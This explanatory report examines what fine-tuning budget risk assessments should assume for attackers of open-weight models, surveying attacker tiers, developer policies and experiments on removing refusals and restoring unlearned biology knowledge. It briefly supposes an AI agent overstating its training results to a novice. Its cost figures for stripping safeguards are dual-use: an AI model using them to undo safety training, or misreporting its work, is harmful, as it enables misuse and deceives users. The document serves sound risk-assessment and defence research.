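# How much fine-tuning effort should a pre-deployment risk assessment assume an attacker has?

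## What is an attacker fine-tuning budget, and why does a risk assessment need one?

An attacker fine-tuning budget is the data, compute, expertise, access and time that the assessors of an AI model assume a malicious person could spend on retraining it. Developers of the most capable models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Many then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's own policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards or no release. But other people can change a model after its release, which may make it more dangerous than the version the developer tested. How much more dangerous depends on their resources, so assessors have to assume a budget, whether or not they state it.

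### How a model is trained and retrained

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights over weeks or months, using billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, which takes far less compute, developers turn the result into a usable product and train it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model, reportedly cost about $10,000. An attacker who starts from a finished model doesn't have to pay for pretraining.

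Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. Developers do it during post-training, and outsiders can then fine-tune the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts with desired answers, which someone has to write or generate, and adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the trainer scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a reliable way to grade attempts instead of a set of desired answers, and usually more compute and engineering, because the model has to generate a great many attempts.

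Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources either method needs. The trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of about 16.8 million weights, an add-on of rank 16 has about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists LoRA among the tools available to a skilled developer with a single server.

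An attacker's options also depend heavily on whether they have the weights. Anyone can download, retrain and redistribute an open-weight model. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends training data to the provider and can use the retrained model, but never receives its weights. Rosati and colleagues (2024) describe this difference in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. An attacker with the weights, whether from an open release or from theft, can change the model's architecture, the training objective and how the model runs. An attacker who uses a service can do only what the provider permits, and typically pays by the amount of training text. The provider can also screen the data and close the account, whereas a developer who has published weights can do neither and cannot take them back.

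### What the attacker wants from the training

Malicious fine-tuning can serve three aims, with very different costs.

Removing refusals generally takes the least effort. A model that declines to explain a dangerous procedure may still be able to explain it, because post-training changed its willingness to answer more than its ability. Anti-refusal training restores that willingness without adding skill. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and the attacker can get them from the safety-trained model with suitable prompts.

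An attacker may instead want to restore knowledge that the developer removed, and the effort this takes depends on how the developer removed it. "Unlearning" methods suppress a topic the model has already learned, often without removing the knowledge itself. Filtering removes dangerous documents from the pretraining data, so the model does not learn their contents and the attacker has to supply the missing material. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, judge that filtering out a whole scientific domain can build a more durable safeguard, while filtering to prevent simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. Retraining is not always necessary, though. In an experiment they cite, a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a source containing the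 answer.

The third aim is to give the model a new skill, one the developer's model never had, such as finding the fault in a failed laboratory protocol. The attacker needs training tasks, a way to grade the attempts, and someone who can tell a good answer from a plausible one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) treat this separately from anti-refusal training. They note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. They also point out that the skills are dual-use, so dangerous ability could be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work. In that case, someone with no bad intent might already have done most of the work an attacker needs.

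### What goes into a budget

A usable budget has at least six entries. The examples in the table are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Component | What the assessors specify | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How many examples or gradable tasks the attacker can get, and of what quality | 5,000 expert-written answers |
| Compute | Which chips the attacker can run, and for how long | Eight chips for a month |
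| Expertise | Skill in machine learning and, separately, knowledge of the harmful field | One experienced engineer, no biologist |
| Access | Possession of the weights, or use of a provider's service | Downloaded weights |
| Time | How long the attacker can keep going, preparation included | Six months |
| Attempts | How many training runs, and how many tries at each task afterwards | 50 runs, 100 tries per task |

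A sum of money measures compute reasonably well, since anyone can look up the rental price of a chip, but it is a poor measure of everything else on the list. Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of adversarial training, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining training data holds attackers back. A low compute cost therefore may not mean that the attack is easy. Money also can't buy access to weights that a developer keeps secure, and hiring a virologist for a weapons project takes time and risks exposure.

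Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists financial capacity as one of six attributes of an attacker, along with technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure and time horizon. Two of Zhang's invented profiles show why the other attributes matter. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who has less than $1,000 and little experience with AI, but has training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and several months. The other is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, better AI skills, little knowledge of its targets and about a week. The group has far more money, but the researcher is the one who could recognise bad advice about microbiology.

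The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Zhang asks whether testers should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in 5 tries or once in 100, and the choice can decide the result. If a model succeeds 3 percent of the time and the tries are independent, it has a 14 percent chance of at least one success in 5 tries and a 95 percent chance in 100. An attacker who can recognise a success and tolerate the failures in effect has a much better model.

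Computer security offers a precedent for scoring effort on several scales. Under ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a draft document for the European Union's cybersecurity certification scheme, evaluators award points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity. They rate the effort of devising an attack separately from that of repeating it with a script, then add the two. Separate ratings also suit open-weight models, but adding them does not, because only the first attacker has to devise the attack. As Tse and colleagues explain, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the unsafe derivative for ordinary users to download. Those users then need almost no effort of their own.

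### Capability as a function of the budget

A little notation makes the argument easier to follow. Let S(B) be the highest score, on some test of dangerous capability, that an attacker with budget B can get out of a given model. If F(B) is the set of procedures the attacker can afford, θ the released weights and M the score on the test, then

S(B) = the maximum of M(f(θ)) over all procedures f in F(B).

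This adapts a definition from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which uses the size of the set of procedures as a loose proxy for the adversary's resources. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so S(B) never falls as B grows. If τ is the score that marks the capability threshold, the break-even budget, B*, is the smallest budget at which S(B) reaches τ. If assessors assume an attacker budget of at least B*, they should expect the attacker's fine-tuning to take the model across the threshold.

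Rosati and colleagues use the same structure but measure the budget only in training steps. The defender sets a maximum acceptable level of harmfulness. A model has strong resistance if no number of training steps takes it past that level, which is equivalent to an infinite B*. It has weak resistance if passing the level takes at least a given number of steps, which the defender tries to make as more than the attacker can run. *Representation Noising* (2024) makes this part of its definition of a viable defence, which must require more steps than the attacker has the time or compute for. Weak resistance is the realistic goal. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

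B* is seldom a single number because B is a list. One attacker might reach the threshold with excellent data and modest compute, and another with poor data and a lot of compute, and neither budget is smaller. Assessors can still report one figure if they hold the other entries fixed, such as the chip-hours an experienced engineer with 5,000 good examples would need.

Measurement is the harder problem, since nobody can try every procedure in F(B). Henderson and colleagues gave their simulated adversary 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings, even for a very small model and a simple classification task. The score a test team reaches is therefore only a lower bound on S(B). A team that brings the model to the threshold has shown that B* is no higher than the budget it used, but a team that fails hasn't shown that B* is higher, because it may have overlooked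 a better method.

### Evaluator effort, assumed budget and real budget

Evaluator effort is what the testers spend. It differs from the budget they assume an attacker has, and both differ from what real attackers have. Any of these can be larger or smaller than the others. A developer's own staff know the model and its training software better than almost any outsider, but they may have only weeks before a launch, while an attacker has as long as copies of the weights remain in circulation. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, which is separate from what the tests themselves cost.

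The real budget is the hardest of these to know, because there are many possible attackers, the price of a given amount of training changes, and new methods appear after the release. An assumed budget is a judgement about those unknown attackers. Zhang proposes that testers write this judgement down in advance and match their elicitation (the work of drawing out the most a model can do) to it. Tests for an attacker with basic skills might use only prompts designed to get around refusals, while tests for an expert would add fine-tuning and purpose-built software around the model. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate elicitation, and two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk when they assume different attackers.

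### Why zero and infinity are both poor assumptions

Assessors who test only the model as released set the fine-tuning budget to zero, measure S(0) and treat it as the risk. Wallace and colleagues call this the "one key flaw" of the usual tests for open-weight releases. In their tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so the score did not show how much biology knowledge it contained. But the practice is common. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. A budget of zero can be defensible for a closed model whose weights are secure and whose provider offers no fine-tuning. It is wrong for an open-weight model even without an attacker, since Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken a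 model's safeguards.

Assuming an unlimited budget would make the assessment uninformative, even though it looks like the cautious choice. An attacker with unlimited data, compute and expertise could pretrain their own model and would not need the one under review. S(B) would then depend on the state of the science, and would be the same for a toy model as for the most capable model in the world. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can train from scratch and leave them to policies that control access to compute.

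Henderson and colleagues ran into a small version of the problem. They measure a pretrained model's value to an adversary as the best score attainable with it minus the best score attainable with a network with random weights, given the same data and number of trials. Their test task was inferring a person's gender from a short professional biography. The random network reached over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples, so the pretrained model could add almost nothing. The researchers had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their" before they could learn anything about the model from the task.

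The informative budgets therefore lie above zero and below the cost of building an equivalent model from scratch. In practice the upper end may be much lower, because an attacker can also start from models that are already available. This is the question of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. If an older open-weight model has the same break-even budget for the same threshold, the new release doesn't reduce what the attacker must spend to reach that threshold, however low the budget is.

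## Which attackers do risk assessments have in mind, and what could each afford?

Some risk policies rank attackers by how well they could modify a model, and others by their funding and their knowledge of weapons or hacking. Setting a fine-tuning budget requires both kinds of information, but the policies rarely specify an amount of compute or data, so assessors have to choose those amounts themselves.

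### Four tiers of engineering ability

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users do not change the weights. They run the model with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have one server, typically with eight GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and use public tools for LoRA, other fine-tuning and model editing. Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build the software that lets a model act as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools. Well-resourced actors have expertise, proprietary data, money and compute comparable to those of a team at an AI developer.

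The provider of a closed model can refuse some of these attackers access, but an open-weight release gives all four tiers access at once. Staging the release only delays this. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights for anyone to download after it had finished its safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. This standard is demanding because a small test team can hardly match a rival developer's staff.

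The tiers also leave out how much an attacker knows about the field they would use to cause harm. Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher is trained in microbiology but would still count as an ordinary user or, at best, a beginner among the skilled developers.

### How developers describe the adversary

The large American developers mostly describe attackers in terms of the field where they would do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two kinds of attacker who might seek chemical or biological weapons. For known weapons, the attackers are individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For novel weapons, the attacker is a "well-resourced team", for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the higher threshold, for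 novel weapons, if it lets that team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the stronger attacker was a moderately resourced state programme with its own expert teams, but this has since changed. The 2025 version also gave testers more guidance on fine-tuning than the current one does. Testers had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, and to allow for advances in techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", meaning one without extensive custom infrastructure or confidential information. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

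OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair. At its High threshold, a model gives a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. At the Critical threshold, a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention. Neither definition includes a sum of money. For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes what the model can do and how well defended the target is, but says little about the attacker. These descriptions may soon change. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a revision was under way, though OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

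Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the attackers of concern for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "low to medium resourced actors", but Google does not put a figure on those resources. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists three levels of attacker for biological and chemical weapons: small cells with low or moderate skill, well-resourced groups with high skill, and groups with extensive resources that want to develop something new.

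Meta also bases its assumptions about attackers on how it plans to release a model. When it tests safeguards on a closed model, it assumes competent and motivated attackers who can only send prompts. If it plans to publish the weights or offer fine-tuning, it adds attackers who can train the model further. It may also consider what misuse would cost and whether attackers could get compute, restricted materials and a laboratory. Meta has promised to report the time and resources its evaluators use, which would let outsiders compare the evaluators' effort with that of the attackers it describes.

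RAND, an American research institute, attaches numbers to its adversaries, but for a different crime. Its 2024 scale of "operational capacity" ranks attempts to steal a model's weights:

- OC1 is roughly one capable person with several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is one such person with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million.
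- OC4 is about 100 people with a year and up to $10 million.
- OC5 is about 1,000 people with years to spend and up to $1 billion.

An assessor can use the format, which lists an attacker's people, time and money together, but not the rankings, because breaking into a network and retraining a model take different skills.

Google reasons that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with these weapons are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal weights. Security therefore keeps many of the attackers who worry Google most from getting a closed model's weights to fine-tune. Anthropic's 2025 security standard for models at the lower weapons threshold instead made an exception for some of the best-resourced attackers. It did not have to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because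 further tests should confirm that the model would not add much to what they could already do. Once a developer publishes the weights, low-resourced actors no longer have to steal them, and the only limits left are on what people can do with the model.

### What each tier could afford

The table below gives a rough budget for each of the four tiers. Entries in plain type come from Tse and colleagues, except the PhDs and the "millions of dollars", which come from Anthropic. Entries in italics are illustrative estimates or calculations, assuming GPUs rent for $3 an hour each.

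| Tier | Skill | Training data | Training compute | Cost of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Running models, published jailbreaks, ready-made tools | *None* | None, since they do not modify weights | *$0* |
| Skilled developers | Public LoRA, fine-tuning and model-editing tools | *1,000 to 10,000 examples, public or written by a model* | One node; *8 GPUs for 30 days, or 5,760 GPU-hours* | *About $17,000* |
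| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning, model editing, agent engineering | *10,000 to 100,000 examples, some from hired experts* | *64 GPUs for 90 days, or about 138,000 GPU-hours* | *About $415,000* |
| Well-resourced actors | Comparable to a developer's team; recent PhDs | Proprietary data | Comparable to a developer's team; *1 million GPU-hours* | "Millions of dollars"; *$3 million for compute alone* |

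At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the same money would buy twice as much training, so an assessment that states its budget only in dollars becomes less cautious as prices fall. A skilled developer could afford the $10,000 that fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 reportedly cost. The seven-figure compute budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss exceeds the professional team's budget and may be close to the one in the last row.

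The last row combines two descriptions that do not quite match. The millions in Anthropic's description have to pay for a whole weapons programme, including laboratory space, materials and staff, so the team might have only a fraction left for compute. A group with resources comparable to a leading developer's could spend far more than $3 million. An assessor who writes "well-resourced" without a figure could mean either, and the two could differ by a factor of ten or more.

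The data column is the least certain. Examples for anti-refusal training cost very little, but an attacker can buy examples that teach a new skill only if they can find experts willing to help. A professional team with $415,000 for GPUs but no biologist might have no useful data to train on.

### Does the weakest user inherit the strongest publisher's budget?

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between tiers more important than any single tier. Once one group has modified a model and published the result, everyone else can skip the training. In the notation used earlier, a user with budget B who works alone can get a score of at most S(B) out of the model. Suppose that P is the set of people willing to publish what they make, and that B<sub>j</sub> is the budget of publisher j. The same user can then reach

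the larger of S(B) and the maximum of S(B<sub>j</sub>) over all publishers j in P.

If this is right, an assessor needs to ask what the strongest publisher could afford, not what a typical malicious user could. But the strongest publisher may be much weaker than the strongest attacker. The formula also assumes that the user can run the model as well as the publisher can. A download contains only the results of the training, so the user still has to recognise a good answer, make enough attempts and carry out the physical steps of an attack.

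Almost anyone might publish a model that has had anti-refusal training. The training costs little, and many people who do it have no wish to harm anybody. Some simply dislike refusals. Tse and colleagues expect "uncensored" variants to appear, and want even a model in their lowest risk category to remain acceptably safe after such changes.

A group that has paid to teach a model a weapons skill has good reasons to keep the model private. Publishing it would give away the group's advantage, attract investigators and show defenders what to prepare for. A criminal group might prefer to sell access, which lets customers use the skill while the weights stay private. Exceptions include an ideological group that wants as many attacks as possible and a member who leaks the model.

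The number of capable groups matters as much as their motives. In a hypothetical case where 50 groups could produce a certain derivative, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 percent. With five such groups, it is about 10 percent. The argument is therefore strongest for modifications that many skilled developers could make, and weaker for those that only a few well-resourced actors could make.

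Nobody can recall an unsafe derivative. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses this about open-weight models in general. A hosting platform can delete a page but not the files that people have already saved. If 50 people a day downloaded an unsafe derivative and the platform removed it after a week, 350 copies would remain, and any of their owners could upload it again under another name. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for tracing a derivative to its source, but people can defeat these techniques with some effort.

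Removing a derivative from a well-known platform still has some value, because ordinary users tend to search for models there and many would not look further. Removal does less against a patient attacker, who needs to find only one copy. Age is not much protection either, because a derivative that was good enough to help with a particular weapon will still be good enough years later, even if better models have made it less appealing for everyday work.

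Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary users can download and run an unsafe derivative of a model directly. But they also note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

Running a large model seems to be much less of a barrier than retraining one, judging by the memory each requires. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of a node with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on the node, with some loss of quality. Conventional full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights and the optimiser's records. That comes to about 16,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 200 of these GPUs, not counting the training data.

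At $3 per GPU-hour, the node costs $24 an hour to rent, so 40 hours would cost $960. Even Zhang's graduate researcher, with less than $1,000, could just about afford that. Setting up the software takes some skill, and the rental leaves a payment record, but an attacker could avoid both if someone else hosted the derivative as a service. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed in the same way, needs only 15 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card.

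High running costs therefore protect best against threats that require the very largest models. Some threats don't require models that large. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI notes that malicious groups do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm, and that capable mid-tier systems already give them a meaningful advantage.

The case for assuming that attackers inherit other people's fine-tuning is therefore strong for anti-refusal training and weaker for new skills. An assessor could reasonably assume that every user of an open-weight model has a copy without refusals. To assume that every user also has the product of a secret $3 million training programme, the assessor would have to explain who would publish it.

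### The honest fine-tuner

A university or biotechnology company might, without intending any harm, fine-tune an open-weight model to plan experiments or find faults in laboratory protocols, and then share it with other scientists. But as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, the skills that make such a model useful can also be the ones a weapons maker lacks.

The honest fine-tuner avoids most of the obstacles that hold back a malicious publisher. They can hire experts openly, train on a laboratory's own records and apply for public money for compute. Publication is often the purpose of the project, and hosting platforms have little reason to remove the result, so it stays up and is easy to find. An attacker can then download the specialised model and, if it still refuses, apply a little anti-refusal training.

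This changes what the break-even budget should measure. If someone has already published a specialist model, the attacker starts from that model instead of the developer's original release, and the remaining cost may be small. To allow for this, an assessor has to guess which legitimate projects will follow a release. That's difficult, but perhaps no harder than guessing the budgets of secret groups, since scientific institutions describe their projects in public.

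How much the by-product adds is uncertain and depends on the field and the tasks. A model trained to improve crop yields may gain little that matters for weapons, while one trained to fix failed virology experiments could gain a lot. An honest team may also leave out the most hazardous material. A Meta policy partly covers this problem. Before Meta publishes weights or offers fine-tuning, it plans to do its own training on the relevant domain and estimate an upper bound on the model's abilities. If the training tasks resemble those of real scientific projects, the same test covers both honest and malicious fine-tuners.

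### Can AI agents replace the missing expertise?

The tiers assume that skill is scarce, but a good AI agent that writes code and runs experiments might let an ordinary user do what now takes a skilled developer. Whether this has happened depends on which skill the attacker lacks.

Machine-learning skill may be the easier kind for AI to replace. Anthropic thinks AI research and development probably suits the current strengths of AI systems. Its threshold for automating that work is met only if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. An attacker needs much less than that, because following a published fine-tuning recipe does not require inventing anything.

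An agent may still help a novice less than it helps a developer. Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than from a model alone. A novice working alone has no such workflow and no colleagues to notice mistakes.

Mistakes are also easier to notice in some attacks than in others. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can check the result by asking a few forbidden questions. It is harder to check whether a model has learned to fix failed virology protocols, and a novice who is told that the training succeeded has no way of knowing whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. An agent that overstated its results could leave that novice worse off than having no agent, because the novice might waste months on a model that doesn't work.

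Safeguards on commercial agents may not do much to prevent attackers from getting help with the engineering. A script for LoRA training looks the same whether the data is about cooking or nerve agents, so an attacker could ask an agent for the code without showing it the data. The agent's developer is more likely to notice if the attacker also wants help writing or grading the dangerous examples.

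In cybersecurity, agents have gone further towards replacing the attacker's own knowledge of the field. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Success is also easy to check in software, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. Astra is a closed model with safeguards, so not every attacker can use this ability, but an assessor can no longer assume that a serious cyberattack needs a skilled human at every stage. Biology still involves physical work, so even an attacker with perfect instructions from an agent would need manual skill and a laboratory.

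Agents also make expertise hard to budget for, because an attacker can use the model under review, once it has no refusals, to help with its own further training. The set of procedures within the attacker's budget, F(B), then depends on the model as well as the attacker, and a more capable release gives the same person more options. An assessor could test this by giving someone with no machine-learning experience the model, a node and a month, and comparing the result with an engineer's. Without such a test, it would be prudent to expect the novice to match the engineer at removing refusals, but unsafe to assume that the novice would either succeed or fail at teaching the model a new skill.

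## What have experiments shown about the cost of undoing safeguards when the weights are available?

Researchers usually measure the durability of a built-in safeguard by the number of adversarial training steps it withstands. Each step runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. The number of steps is a loose measure of the computation an attack takes, since batches vary in size and larger models need more computation per example. Some researchers also record GPU-hours, which an assessor can price. Published results range from a single step undoing much of a safeguard to 10,000 steps failing to undo one. Much of the difference depends on whether the model ever learned what the attacker wants from it.

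### Removing refusals

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 removed models' refusals for a few hundred dollars or less, with little data. In one from 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, cite a 2023 experiment in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues used as few as ten examples to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

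Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader set of tests in *TamperBench*, and no model resisted every attack. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. The most harmful method, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, averaged 0.84, but plain LoRA training on harmful examples averaged 0.81, so an attacker hardly needs the newest technique. Harmless training data did less damage. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

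Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on that test from 59 to 18 percent. An attacker has little use for a model that never refuses but gives poor answers, so an assessment that measures only refusals can overstate the danger of a crude attack.

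Larger models were no more resistant, at least up to 70 billion weights. With 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. These are only two larger models, but an assessor has no reason from these results to assume that anti-refusal training needs more data as models grow.

The same team tested defences meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning, and how well they worked depended on the attacker's assumed budget. With settings tuned by the researchers, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, both defences the researchers tuned left scores of 0.82 or higher on every model. A defence like this might help a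 provider that limits what customers can train on, but not the publisher of an open-weight model.

### Restoring knowledge that the developer suppressed

Researchers mostly measure removed knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of non-hazardous multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting point for many of these experiments, scores about 70 percent.

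In 2024, unlearning briefly seemed able to survive a serious attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first suppresses the hazardous knowledge, then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the original weights so that the knowledge stays suppressed in the attacked copy. A second training objective is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against up to 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps, and reported that adversaries could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps. They assumed that the attacker would not use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute.

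Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model. They used the same code and settings but ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the model back to about 45 percent on WMDP-Bio. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60 percent. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate reports of unlucky runs of the attacks.

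Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. TAR had worked partly by making the first steps of an attack unstable, and a routine adjustment to the training settings largely removed that instability. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology papers, which the developers had never meant the model to unlearn, also restored much of the unlearned knowledge. This matters when estimating how much effort an attacker must spend on data, because an attacker who can use harmless papers does not have to collect hazardous ones.

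In the original tests of Representation Noising, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, the protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Those tests always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the protected model became almost as harmful as an unprotected one in the worst of five runs at two of the learning rates they tried.

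Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For every method that left the model useful in other respects, some attack restored more than 30 percentage points on WMDP-Bio. One method had cut the score to 24 percent, and the best attack brought it back to 71 percent, as high as before the unlearning. A single step with 64 examples restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

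TAR did best in this comparison, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. This doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues, whose attacks ran for 1,000 steps. An assessor would have called TAR durable if they assumed a 16-step attacker, but not if they assumed a 1,000-step attacker. Both attacks are small for a skilled developer with one server.

TAR's durability also came with damage to the model's other abilities. In Qi and colleagues' tests, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 74 percent to 5 percent, and the model often answered innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. According to Casper and colleagues, safeguards that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to come with major losses of knowledge and fluency. They also note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands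 of adversarial examples, while the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, try to capture both problems in one number. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At step t, Safety(t) is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The "tamper resistance integral" is the area under the curve of

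Safety(t) × Capability(t),

and published scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two means that a model cannot score well by becoming useless. Of 11 models, the TAR version of Llama 3 came last, with about 0.15. A version with a different defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, but the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap between those two models means nothing.

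The integral is less useful for setting a budget than the curve behind it. A model that scores 0.4 for 250 steps and 0.2 for the next 250 has the same integral as one that scores 0.3 throughout. The first model is safer if the assumed attacker can run 200 steps, but the second may be safer if the attacker can run 500. To find a break-even budget, an assessor needs to know when the hazardous score crosses the threshold, which an average over the whole attack doesn't show.

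### Restoring knowledge that the model never learned

Filtering the pretraining data has produced the strongest result so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list, which was 8 or 9 percent of the documents. A more selective filter used a small language model to check the flagged documents and took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

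The researchers then trained the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood this training for more than ten times as long as comparison models with post-training safeguards. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material.

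The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, those 34 GPU-hours would cost about $100, though *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives a figure of about $200. So even the longest attack in this group of experiments was well within the budget of Zhang's graduate researcher, who has less than $1,000.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for a long time but tried few variations. They made four runs, two with LoRA and two that retrained all the weights, using the same collection of papers and the same learning rate. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack, and Qi and colleagues overturned earlier claims with smaller changes to the settings. The models O'Brien's team tested were also weak by current standards, because the team stopped scaling up once the unfiltered version reached 50 percent on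 WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on that test, so the team relied on harder sets of questions that exclude such shortcuts. Nobody has shown that filtering would protect a model a hundred times larger as well.

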